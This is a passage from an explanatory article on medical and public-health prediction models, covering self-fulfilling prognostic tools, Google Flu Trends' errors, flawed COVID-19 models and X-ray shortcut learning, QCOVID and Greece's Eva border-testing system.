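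π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues then define two properties.

- The model and threshold are self-fulfilling if the AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment: AUROC(π_f) ≥ AUROC(π₀).
- The model is harmful to a group if the group's outcomes get worse. When Y = 1 is a good outcome such as survival, this means P_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < P₀(Y = 1 | X = x), where the subscripts refer to the new and old policies.

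This meaning of "self-fulfilling" is narrower and more technical than the usual one. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* traces the term to the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1948 used it for a false belief that changes people's behaviour in a way that makes the belief true. Under the new definition, the prediction need not start out false, and a model that changes nothing also counts.

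Van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example is radiotherapy that relieves symptoms in people with end-stage cancer. It has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, but they also respond better to radiation.

Suppose the hospital treated all of its last 200 patients (these figures are invented). Of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 survived for six months, and of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 did. The model correctly learns survival rates of 60% and 40%. The hospital sets a treatment threshold of 50%, so it now treats only patients with slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy did nothing for that group, and it had raised survival among patients with fast-growing tumours by 15 percentage points. The results for the next 200 patients are as follows.

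| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Deaths within six months | 100 | 115 |
| Share of survivors whom the model rated higher (sensitivity) | 60/100 = 60% | 60/85 = 71% |
| Share of deaths that the model rated lower (specificity) | 60/100 = 60% | 75/115 = 65% |
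| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Here a "case" is a survivor. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in the preprint of their paper that the AUROC of a model with only two possible scores is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. In this example, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to about 0.68 while 15 more people die. Withdrawing the treatment made the group with the worse prognosis do even worse, so the two groups became easier to tell apart. A hospital that watched only the AUROC would conclude that its tool had improved.

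In general, if a hospital reserves a treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment never worsens the outcome in either group, the AUROC cannot fall. The policy is harmful whenever it takes the treatment away from a group that benefited. This holds however accurate the model was on old records, so a successful external validation does not rule out harm. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. The result therefore does not require extreme assumptions, but the simulations cannot show how often hospitals adopt such policies.

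Doctors sometimes favour patients with a good prognosis, for example when ventilators are scarce. Scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagined a hospital that gives intensive rehabilitation after knee replacement mainly to patients predicted to recover well. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the prediction.

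A rising AUROC can also be a good sign. Whether it is depends on what doctors did before and which patients the new policy treats. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination of these for their simple setting.

| Patients treated under the new policy | Policy before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
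| Those with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

Hospitals using the pneumonia model would have admitted only high-risk patients, where previously they had admitted many others too. If they had sent people with asthma home, some patients with low scores would have died, and the AUROC would probably have fallen. The theorem does not strictly apply, because doctors in the 1990s were already treating asthma patients differently from others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such policies to later work. But the comparison suggests that the fall in AUROC would have exposed the error about asthma, though only after patients had died, while harm from the radiotherapy model could continue unnoticed.

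### What calibration reveals

In the radiotherapy example, a check of calibration would have found something wrong. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 25% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated under a policy that treats only some patients if and only if, for every group x,

π_f(x) = π₀(x) or P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) = P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x).

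Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment in this two-group setting, each group must either receive the same treatment as before or be unaffected by treatment. Deploying the model therefore doesn't change anyone's expected outcome.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues go slightly too far in calling such a model useless for treatment decisions, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If radiotherapy had not helped with either kind of tumour, a model that led the hospital to stop giving it to half the patients would have stayed perfectly calibrated and spared those patients the side effects.

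Poor calibration after deployment is also easy to misinterpret. Staff might conclude that the patients had changed and refit the radiotherapy model to recent records, which would include the harm done by the first model. The new version would predict survival of 60% and 25% and still rank the fast-growing group lower, so that group would still be denied treatment. Later checks would show no problem, because the new version would be calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.68.

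### Useful warnings that look like errors

The nurse's visits in the invented hospital caused the opposite problem, making a successful warning look like a false alarm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts whether ward patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff try to prevent this with fluids and hydrocortisone.

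Suppose, with invented figures again, that a ward has 100 patients at 50% risk and 100 at 10% risk, and that the tool flags everyone in the first group. Before staff start acting on the alerts, 60 patients develop low blood pressure, and the AUROC is 0.74. Treatment then halves the risk among flagged patients, which prevents 25 cases but lowers the tool's positive predictive value from 50% to 25% and its AUROC to 0.63. If treatment lowered their risk to 10%, the AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance, because staff had acted on the alerts so effectively.

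*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes the same difficulty with a model that identifies people at risk of HIV so that doctors can offer preventive drugs. The more infections the drugs prevent, the more biased the estimate of the model's accuracy becomes. A hospital may therefore withdraw a tool that saves lives because its measured accuracy has fallen.

### Feedback in tools already in use

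Researchers have begun to measure parts of this process in working hospitals. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports on detailed records of how BEACON, a deployed warning model, behaved and what clinicians did next. The frequency of laboratory testing was 74% in the four hours after an alarm, compared with 60% in randomly chosen control periods (hazard ratio 1.84, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

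BEACON partly treats a recent laboratory order as a sign that clinicians are worried. An alarm may prompt a test, and the order for that test then becomes evidence for the next prediction. A patient's score can also fall simply because the data are getting old, and a clinician may take the lower score as a sign of recovery. An earlier test on stored data had found that the frequency of measurement had only a minor effect, but the effect was much larger in use.

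The alarms may not have caused the increase in testing, because a doctor may have noticed the patient's deterioration at the same time as the alarm and ordered the test independently. The comparison also covers only what clinicians did, so it does not show whether patients fared better or worse.

Changes in accuracy after deployment are still harder to interpret. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a model that predicts death after surgery had a modestly but significantly lower AUROC than in the original study. Clinicians had intervened in some cases because of the model's output, so successful treatment might explain part of the decline. But the original model was built on both inpatients and outpatients, while the new study covered inpatients, and a change in the mix of patients can lower the AUROC even when the model's output doesn't affect treatment.

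*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting feedback by testing interventions, on the principle that the outcome in such cases depends on the prediction as well as the patient. It also cites evidence that a model's false positive rate increases when people rely too heavily on the model and its developers later retrain it on the resulting data.

### Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

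Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to say which treatment a prediction assumes. Under their approach, called prediction under interventions, a tool would give a patient's risk with and without the treatment, instead of one risk under current care. In the radiotherapy example, a doctor would see 60% survival with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with treatment but 25% without it for fast-growing ones. The model's mistake would then be obvious, because the figures would show that treatment improves survival only for patients with fast-growing tumours.

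Adding treatment to a model's inputs is not enough to estimate a patient's risk with and without it. PREDICT, a model built on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand, includes the use of blood-pressure drugs. For one 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the drugs, it estimates a five-year risk of cardiovascular disease of 15%. Changing the entry to "no drugs" lowers the estimate to 11%, probably because doctors prescribe these drugs to people who already have high blood pressure or other problems that the model does not include. A patient who took the lower figure as advice to stop taking her tablets would be seriously mistaken.

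Fitting the model only to untreated patients has the same problem, because untreated patients tend to be healthier. Restricting the data to treated patients is also common. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, found that all 58 studies used only people who had received it, even though eleven of the studies aimed to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

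To make valid predictions, analysts need a record of why doctors chose each treatment, including factors that the final tool will not use. They also need to know when treatment started and stopped, and they must assume that the data include every important reason for the choice, an assumption they cannot fully check. For some decisions, ordinary records are not enough. If every pneumonia patient with asthma went to intensive care, analysts cannot use any statistical method to estimate from those records alone what would have happened to these patients at home.

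Because randomised trials assign treatments by chance, doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment don't distort the results. But the trials are often small, exclude many of the patients doctors see in practice, and become harder to interpret when participants stop taking the treatment. Caruana and colleagues also point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' care just to get cleaner data. For example, a hospital could not ethically choose at random which pneumonia patients with asthma to send home.

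### Trials of deployment and the case for monitoring

Another approach is to test the effect of using the tool. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. Such a trial would have shown that the radiotherapy policy was harmful, because the group treated under the model would have had more deaths, whatever the model's AUROC. Hospitals have run similar trials of alerts about deteriorating patients.

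Such trials are slow and expensive, and they evaluate a single version of a tool, so the result may no longer apply if the developer later changes the model. Hospitals could instead keep withholding the output for a few randomly chosen patients, which would also show how accurate the model is when nobody acts on it. But as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes, this becomes ethically difficult once clinicians depend on the tool, because patients without a prediction may get worse care.

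These costs are the main argument for monitoring accuracy and updating the model when it declines. Hospitals already hold most of the data they need to do this, and patients and diseases do change over time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from the American and European medicines regulators recommends monitoring after approval, focused mainly on predictive performance. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics quoted in the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, thought self-fulfilling predictions were less of a problem for diagnostic tools, which he said were more common in Britain's National Health Service than tools that predict outcomes. A doctor's later decisions do not change whether a tumour was present on a scan. Simpson still considered randomised trials the proper way to judge whether a tool helps patients.

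Monitoring a tool that predicts a future event is much more informative if it also covers treatment. A hospital that tracked decisions made with the radiotherapy model would have seen treatment stop for patients with fast-growing tumours and their survival fall from 40% to 25%. This is still weaker evidence than a trial, since other policies may have changed in the same months.

Updating a model also carries risks. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated updates with data from two American academic centres and found that adding laboratory results could cause a model to miss alerts. It did not establish that patients would have been harmed. It also raises the possibility that, three hours into a visit, clinicians order tests because they already expect to admit the patient. If so, an updated model may be partly predicting doctors' intentions, much as the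 pneumonia model's predictions reflected the practice of sending people with asthma to intensive care.

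## Google Flu Trends: influenza estimated from web searches

The care-management score and the pneumonia model were trained on patients' records, but Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used Google searches to estimate how much influenza was circulating in the United States. It made no predictions about individual patients. Its intended users, public-health agencies, could compare each estimate with an official figure one to two weeks later, so errors were much easier to notice than in the care-management score. According to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015 after overestimating flu between 2011 and 2013.

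### From search queries to a weekly estimate

The official figure came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week, a network of medical practices and clinics tells CDC what share of its visits are for influenza-like illness, which means a fever of at least 37.8°C with a cough or sore throat and no other known cause. This share is an indirect measure of influenza. *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* cites studies in which between 20% and 70% of people tested with such symptoms during the flu season had influenza. Google's estimate was even less direct, because it used searches to predict these visits.

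*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the first model, built by a team from Google and CDC. The team took weekly counts of the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and divided each count by the number of all searches made in the same place that week. It then tested every query, without selecting any for their meaning, by measuring how closely each one's share of searches had followed CDC's figures in each of nine regions between 2003 and 2007.

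The team ranked the queries by average correlation and added them to the model from the top down. The fit on held-back weeks was best with 45 queries, all of which seemed to relate to flu or similar illnesses. It dropped sharply after the 81st, "oscar nominations". The final model was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε,

where P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, Q is the combined share of searches made up by the 45 queries, ε is the error, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The team estimated β₀ and β₁ once, from 1,152 data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions), and used the same two numbers everywhere. On 42 later weeks that had played no part in building the model, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures.

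The estimates had a lag of about one day, whereas CDC's reports took one to two weeks. In early February 2008 the model showed a steep rise in the mid-Atlantic states, which CDC data later confirmed. With that much notice, a health agency could send people to identify the virus, arrange extra vaccine capacity in the region or alert the local media. Ginsberg and colleagues intended the estimates to prompt such investigations, not to replace laboratory tests or reports from doctors. They also warned that healthy people might search out of panic during a pandemic, which would make the estimates too high.

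### A missed wave and an exaggerated winter

Within months, in the spring of 2009, a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, spread through the United States. Google's national estimates were too low rather than too high, and stayed below the normal baseline from May to August. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of estimates with official data. The table gives the share of visits for flu-like illness in the peak week of the two worst episodes.

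| | Spring 2009, observed | Spring 2009, Google | 2012–13, observed | 2012–13, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 4.9% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| New York City | 14.3% | 1.4% | 5.9% | 12.7% |

The New York City row is a rougher comparison because the observed figures are for emergency departments in the city, while Google's spring 2009 estimate is for the whole state. Even so, the estimate hardly changed during the city's largest flu epidemic of the decade.

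Google replaced the model in September 2009. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that the new version used about 160 queries and the old one about 40, with only 11 in common. The new version matched the spring wave well, but Google had used data from that wave to build it, so the autumn wave was the real test. The national estimate for autumn was close, peaking at 7.1% against an observed 7.7%.

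The estimates later became too high. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that they exceeded CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and overshot the 2011–12 season by more than 50%. Olson and colleagues, however, judged the estimates before 2012–13 to be relatively accurate. Both analyses found serious errors in the winter of 2012–13, when Google's national estimates put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early and its peak three weeks too late.

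Google had chosen its queries by their correlation with flu data, but this measure gave little sign of either failure. Correlation measures how closely two series rise and fall together, regardless of their size, so an estimate that was always double the true figure would have a perfect correlation of 1. In 2012–13 the squared correlation with national data was 0.90. For the spring of 2009, Olson and colleagues calculated 0.91, although the model had detected almost none of the excess illness. But Cook and colleagues, who used a slightly different period and left out two weeks of intense news coverage, found a correlation of only 0.29.

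### What went wrong

Cook and colleagues had access to Google's own query counts, which provide direct evidence that people's searches changed in 2009. Searches about complications of flu, such as pneumonia, had made up 42% of the first model's search volume, and searches about flu symptoms only 8%. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the official figures closely, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below the level the old relation implied. This was a dataset shift in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcome. Many people searched for "swine flu", but searches for that phrase had not followed flu activity in earlier years, so neither model included it.

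The reasons for the change are less certain. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different words when they fall ill in warm weather, and that searches about complications became less common. They also point out that people with mild symptoms were more likely to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figure without any change in searches.

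Lazer and colleagues conclude that the first model was "part flu detector, part winter detector", and they blame the way its queries were selected. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match the official figures by chance. If one unrelated query in a million did so, there would be 50 of them. Requiring a match in all nine regions gives some protection against chance matches, but much less against searches that rise every winter, because winter comes to all nine regions at once. The data also covered only four winters. Searches about high-school basketball, which is played during the flu season, ranked among the top 100.

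That account of the spring of 2009 is plausible but unproven. The basketball queries were not among the final 45, but a query about bronchitis or antibiotics could have done well partly because people also search for those terms when they have other winter infections. The team could not have discovered this beforehand because they had no CDC data from outside the flu season to fit the model on. Testing on a held-back season would not have helped much, because that season was another ordinary winter.

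News coverage was the usual explanation at the time for the overestimates of 2011–2013. Reports of a bad flu season may have led healthy people to look up symptoms, as Ginsberg and colleagues had feared. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but they doubt that a panic in one winter could keep the estimates high for two years. They also argue that the 2009 model had worked during earlier scares about bird flu and swine flu. However, Google had fitted that model to data from the bird flu scare and the first months of swine flu, which weakens this second argument.

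Lazer and colleagues consider changes to the search engine a more likely cause of the errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches such as "fever" and "cough". These suggestions might have led people who typed in a symptom to search for flu or its treatment. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the errors in the estimates. The timing of the changes also fits this explanation. But the evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the list of queries in the model, and news coverage could have increased the same searches. Olson and colleagues also name the secrecy of the queries as the main obstacle to finding the cause.

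### A plain forecast from old CDC data

An agency deciding whether to use such a system needs to know how much it adds to existing data. Lazer and colleagues therefore compared Google Flu Trends with a simple forecast that used only CDC's delayed reports and the usual seasonal pattern. The average size of the error (the mean absolute error) was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for the simple forecast. Even three-week-old CDC data projected current flu activity better than Google Flu Trends did.

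The plain forecast does well because flu activity usually changes gradually, so a two-week-old report is a good guide to the present. A lead of one or two weeks is therefore less valuable than it sounds. It would matter most at the start of an unexpected wave, when old reports contain no information about the wave. Google Flu Trends missed the start of such a wave in the spring of 2009.

The searches still contained useful information. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with the delayed CDC data, the average error fell to 0.232, about a quarter less than for the plain forecast. Part of the improvement came from correcting Google's recent mistakes. Errors in one week predicted errors in the next, so if the estimates had been running two percentage points too high, analysts, including Google's own, could have subtracted roughly that amount from the latest one.

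Lazer and colleagues thought search data would be most useful for small areas, where CDC could not practically produce its own figures. Olson and colleagues were less hopeful about its value in places that already have good local data. New York City collects daily reports covering more than 95% of its emergency department visits, with a delay of about one day. That system was as fast as Google Flu Trends, was more accurate, and recorded patients' ages.

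### Models that refit every week

Later systems generally combine searches with official data and re-estimate the weights as new figures arrive. One early example, a 2015 model called ARGO, estimated flu-like illness from past flu activity and Google searches together. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, tested a simple model of this type, which predicts flu hospital admissions one week ahead:

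Δyₜ = μ + φ Δyₜ₋₁ + θ εₜ₋₁ + Σ βₖ xₖ,ₜ + εₜ.

Here Δyₜ is the change in admissions since the week before, εₜ₋₁ is the model's previous error, and each xₖ,ₜ is the volume of one search term or group of terms. The computer fits μ, φ, θ and the β's to the latest 104 weeks, predicts the next week, then moves the window forward by a week and fits them again. If people start to search differently, the β's will adjust slowly, since after a month only four of the 104 weeks reflect the new behaviour.

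Adding raw Google search data to this model raised its mean squared error by 54% nationally and 22% across the states over two flu seasons, from October 2022 to April 2024. Djorno and colleagues then grouped rare search terms, smoothed out noise and removed long-term trends. With the cleaned data, the error was 58% lower nationally and 24% lower across the states than without searches. The state result is statistically strong, but the national one is less certain, because one test found no significant difference in average error (P = 0.37) and another just reached significance (P = 0.044). The researchers ran the whole comparison on past data, after the outcomes were known.

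Djorno and colleagues provide much firmer evidence of changes in how searches are measured than anyone had for 2011–2013. Google reports a zero when too few people search for a term. For the same 161 flu-related terms, the share of zeros rose from 64% to 84% between two downloads made two weeks apart in February 2024. Flu itself is very unlikely to explain the rise, because each download also contained the past data. Djorno and colleagues suspect that Google changed its algorithm.

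Flu models are now routinely compared with a plain forecast. CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge in nearly every season since 2013, and since 2021 the teams have predicted hospital admissions instead of visits for flu-like illness. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored 28 models against a baseline that carries forward the latest weekly figure, and the baseline beat nine of them. An ensemble, which takes the median of many teams' forecasts, did better than 27 of the 28, but its central range missed both the rise in November 2023 and the fall in January 2024. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 5, 2025* (2025) still warned that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes.

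These scores do not separate the effect of searches from the effect of everything else in the models. The Delphi forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University made a more direct comparison when it forecast flu and COVID-19 admissions in the winter of 2024–25. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, report that the group tried adding emergency department visits, Google searches for symptoms and measurements of virus in wastewater, and that emergency department visits improved the forecasts most. The group's final COVID-19 model used these visits alongside past admissions in every state that had the data.

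Even with better inputs, the forecasts depended on earlier winters. The group's first COVID-19 forecasts were far too high in states that had no winter wave that year, because they relied on the seasonal pattern of previous years. Flu had its worst season in 15 years, and the models predicted its decline much too early. According to Delphi's fuller report on the season, flu forecast errors were about twice as large around the peak as before or after it. Hospitals also revise their figures after first reporting them, sometimes substantially. When the group reran one of its flu models with the corrected figures, the error fell by about 20%.

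## COVID-19: deciding with little past evidence

Google's team had fitted its flu model to four winters of data, but when COVID-19 reached hospitals in early 2020, nobody had records of earlier patients. Doctors and governments still had to decide immediately whom to test, whom to admit and whom to advise to stay at home. Researchers quickly produced hundreds of prediction models, most of them fitted to a few hundred patients. England's chief medical officer commissioned a score called QCOVID, which drew on the records of millions of people. Greece instead used a system called Eva at its borders, which collected new test results every day and used them to select which travellers to test next.

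### Hundreds of models from a few hundred patients each

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed the new models and kept updating their review for two years. By 7 April 2020, they had found 66 models and rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias. A high risk of bias means flaws in the data or methods have probably made the published accuracy too high, but it does not prove the predictions wrong. A later update raised the count to 232. According to *Update to living systematic review on prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis*, quality was gradually improving, but every model still had a high or unclear risk of bias.

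The final version covers 731 models and tests of models from studies up to February 2021. By then hospitals could easily test for the virus, so the reviewers concentrated on the 606 entries that predicted a future outcome, such as death. They rated 545 of these (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Only seven of the 29 were new models, and the other 22 were tests of existing models from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre. The models for COVID-19 patients had a median C index of 0.81 (for a yes-or-no outcome, the C index is the same as the AUROC). In the 22 low-risk tests, the C index ranged from 0.56 to 0.78.

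The most common fault was too few patients. Half of the new models used data on 414 people or fewer, and the median number who had the predicted outcome was 74. One early diagnostic model combined 18 inputs, including heart rate and headache, although only 26 of the 132 patients in its data had COVID-19. Its developers reported a C index of 0.94, but with so many inputs and so few cases, a formula can easily fit those patients by accident.

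In their haste, some researchers also made the error of leaving out patients who had neither died nor recovered by the end of the study. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients, and three weeks later 15 have died, 45 have gone home and 40 are still on the ward. Leaving out the 40 gives a death rate of 15 in 60, or 25%. If five of those 40 later die, the true rate is 20%.

Other developers had many records, but for diseases other than COVID-19. Three of the earliest models used data on 1.5 million Americans to predict admission for pneumonia and similar events, as a proxy for severe COVID-19. Such a model may correctly rank frail people as being at higher risk than healthy ones, but it cannot reflect anything specific to the new virus. Eight of the 13 general-population models in the final review used proxies of this kind.

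Not all of the problems were due to a shortage of data. A quarter of the 606 entries had a low risk of bias in every respect except the statistical analysis, and Wynants and colleagues think the developers could have done that analysis better with data from the same patients.

Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) found 2,212 studies from January to early October 2020. They kept 415 after a first screening, but only 61 after reading the papers in full and excluding those that documented their methods too poorly (the published version includes 62). They considered none of the models fit for clinical use. Only 13 of the 61 papers reported external validation, and in one of these the "external" images included the training images. A separate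 review with its own criteria, *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, judged 12 of 463 papers mature.

### An X-ray model that recognises the hospital

Many of the imaging studies took their images from public collections that anyone could contribute to. Researchers often combined COVID-19 images from one source with comparison images from another, so the models could tell the two groups apart by differences between the sources rather than by signs of disease.

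Suppose a team collects 1,000 X-rays of people with COVID-19 and 1,000 of people without it. Hospital A, in a city with a severe outbreak, supplies 950 of the COVID-19 images and 50 of the non-COVID images. Hospital B supplies the remaining 50 COVID-19 images and 950 non-COVID images. Radiographers put a small letter on each X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, in the top corner at hospital A and lower down at hospital B.

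The team then trains a neural network on the labelled images. A computer adjusts the network step by step to reduce its errors, without any information about which parts of an image matter medically. Signs of COVID-19 in the lungs vary from patient to patient and resemble those of other kinds of pneumonia. The letter looks the same in every image from hospital A, so the network can reduce its errors much more easily by relying on the letter than on the lungs. A rule that flags every image with the letter in the top corner has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 95% and an AUROC of 0.95, although it uses nothing from the lungs.

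Holding back some of the images for testing would not reveal the problem, because those images come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions. But if a third hospital adopts the model and all its X-rays have the letter in the top corner, the rule will flag every patient and its AUROC will fall to 0.5. A real network would probably combine the letter with some signs of disease and fail less completely.

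DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent deep-learning systems for detecting COVID-19 in radiographs relied on confounding factors instead of disease. They used techniques that show which image features influence a network's output. The systems looked accurate until the researchers tested them on images from new hospitals. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists the shortcuts as side markers, annotations and image borders.

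DeGrave and colleagues warn that external validation is not enough to rule out shortcuts. If the outside images also came from one source for COVID-19 and another for the comparison group, the same shortcuts might work there. Removing everything but the lungs from each image eliminates letters and borders, but not other differences between hospitals. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs this way and still found bias from the choice of database.

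Doctors could read the asthma rule in the pneumonia model and correct it. For an image network, the nearest equivalent is a map of the areas that most affected the output. A bright spot over a letter in the corner would show that the network was using the letter as a shortcut. Some of the studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed had a fault that was harder to detect, because their comparison images came from children. A network could then separate the groups by the size and shape of the chest. The map would highlight the lungs, as a reviewer would expect, so the reviewer might miss the fault.

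An October 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, still cites AUROCs of up to 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity above 90% from such studies as evidence of the value of AI for COVID-19 imaging. A model that relied on the letter in the corner of the image would have achieved the same figures.

### QCOVID and the shielding list

QCOVID, a score for predicting the risk of hospital admission and death from COVID-19, had far more data than most early models. Clift, Coupland and colleagues presented it in October 2020 in *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*. According to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*, the developers used records from 1,205 English general practices. They fitted the score to 6.08 million adults followed from 24 January to 30 April 2020, and validated it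 on 2.17 million people followed during May and June. The 40 inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, neighbourhood deprivation, housing type, and many medical conditions and treatments.

The score gives the probability that a person will catch the virus within 90 days and then die of it, and a second probability for hospital admission. The first can be written as

P(I and D | X) = P(I | X) × P(D | I, X),

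where I is infection, D is death from it and X stands for the inputs. The first factor on the right changes with the amount of virus in circulation and with people's behaviour. The second changes with treatment, vaccines and new variants. QCOVID's developers estimated the product during one spring in which both factors were changing quickly.

People's behaviour that spring also affected the records. In March 2020, the government began advising the most vulnerable people to shield by avoiding nearly all contact with others. If they did, fewer of them caught the virus, and the score may have underestimated the risk for similar people who did not shield. This is the same problem as measuring risk under current care, except that the protection came from isolation rather than intensive care.

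Wynants and colleagues rated QCOVID among the few models with a low risk of bias. External validation showed that it underestimated the danger for high-risk people, but recalibration corrected this.

In February 2021 the National Health Service in England used the QCOVID risk formula to add people to the list of those it advised to shield. A general practitioner who knows a patient can spot a wrong diagnosis in the record used to calculate the patient's score, but cannot tell whether the predicted risks have become inaccurate across the population. There were good reasons to suspect that they had, because the data used to develop the original formula ended in April 2020 and vaccination started on 8 December 2020.

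Wynants and colleagues expected new variants, vaccination and waning immunity to affect calibration more than ranking. If a vaccine halved everybody's risk, the same people would make up the 5% at highest risk, but a score that didn't account for vaccination would put far too many people above a fixed risk threshold. Britain vaccinated the oldest first, however, so for a time an unvaccinated person of 60 could be at greater risk than a vaccinated person of 75. Such a score would rank them in the wrong order.

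The developers therefore rebuilt the score. *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death and hospital admission in adults* describes a new version for people who had received one or two vaccine doses by mid-June 2021, with the current infection rate added to the inputs. The data covered 6.95 million people, but only 81 of the 2,031 deaths occurred 14 days or more after a second dose, so the developers had very few deaths to learn from in the group that would soon include most adults.

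After the omicron variant arrived, Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues fitted a fourth version to data from 1.3 million people who tested positive between December 2021 and March 2022 (*Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults*, 2023). This version estimates risk after infection, so its estimates no longer depend on how likely people are to catch the virus. They published the paper in June 2023, almost 15 months after the last of those tests.

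Checks on the earlier versions took longer still. In May 2023, Lyons, Nafilyan and colleagues published *An external validation of the QCOVID3 risk prediction algorithm*, which tested the third version on 1.66 million vaccinated adults in Wales. In December 2023, Kerr, Millington and colleagues published *External validation of the QCovid 2 and 3 risk prediction algorithms*, which tested the second and third versions in Scotland.

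### How Eva chose whom to test

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test about one in six arrivals. New laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to obtain, according to Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*. The government had planned to choose travellers for testing at random. Instead, from 6 August until about the end of October, it chose them using Eva, a reinforcement learning system, at all 40 of the country's points of entry. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its decisions by observing their results. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, who designed Eva, describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*.

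Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its origin, point of entry, and the age and sex of the person who completed it. Eva first grouped travellers into types, starting with one for each country. Once a week, it ran a regression on the latest 14 days of results to find regions with clearly more infections than the rest of their country, and made each a separate type. Eva could also have used age and sex to define types, but they never helped predict the results, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole family.

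Eva then estimated the prevalence of infection in each type, meaning the share of its travellers who were infected. Only about two in 1,000 travellers tested positive, so the raw share of positive tests was unreliable for countries with few visitors. Eva used the estimate

p̂ = (α + positive tests) / (α + β + all tests).

The numbers α and β come from the results for other types whose countries were under similar entry rules, and they act like a set of earlier tests. Suppose α is 1 and β is 499, equivalent to one positive result in 500 tests. If one of ten travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 10%, but the estimate is 2/510, or 0.4%. If 20 of 2,000 travellers from a large country test positive, the raw rate is 1% and the estimate is 21/2,500, or 0.8%. The large country ranks higher because the evidence about it is much stronger. Eva discarded old results so that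 the estimates could follow a sudden outbreak.

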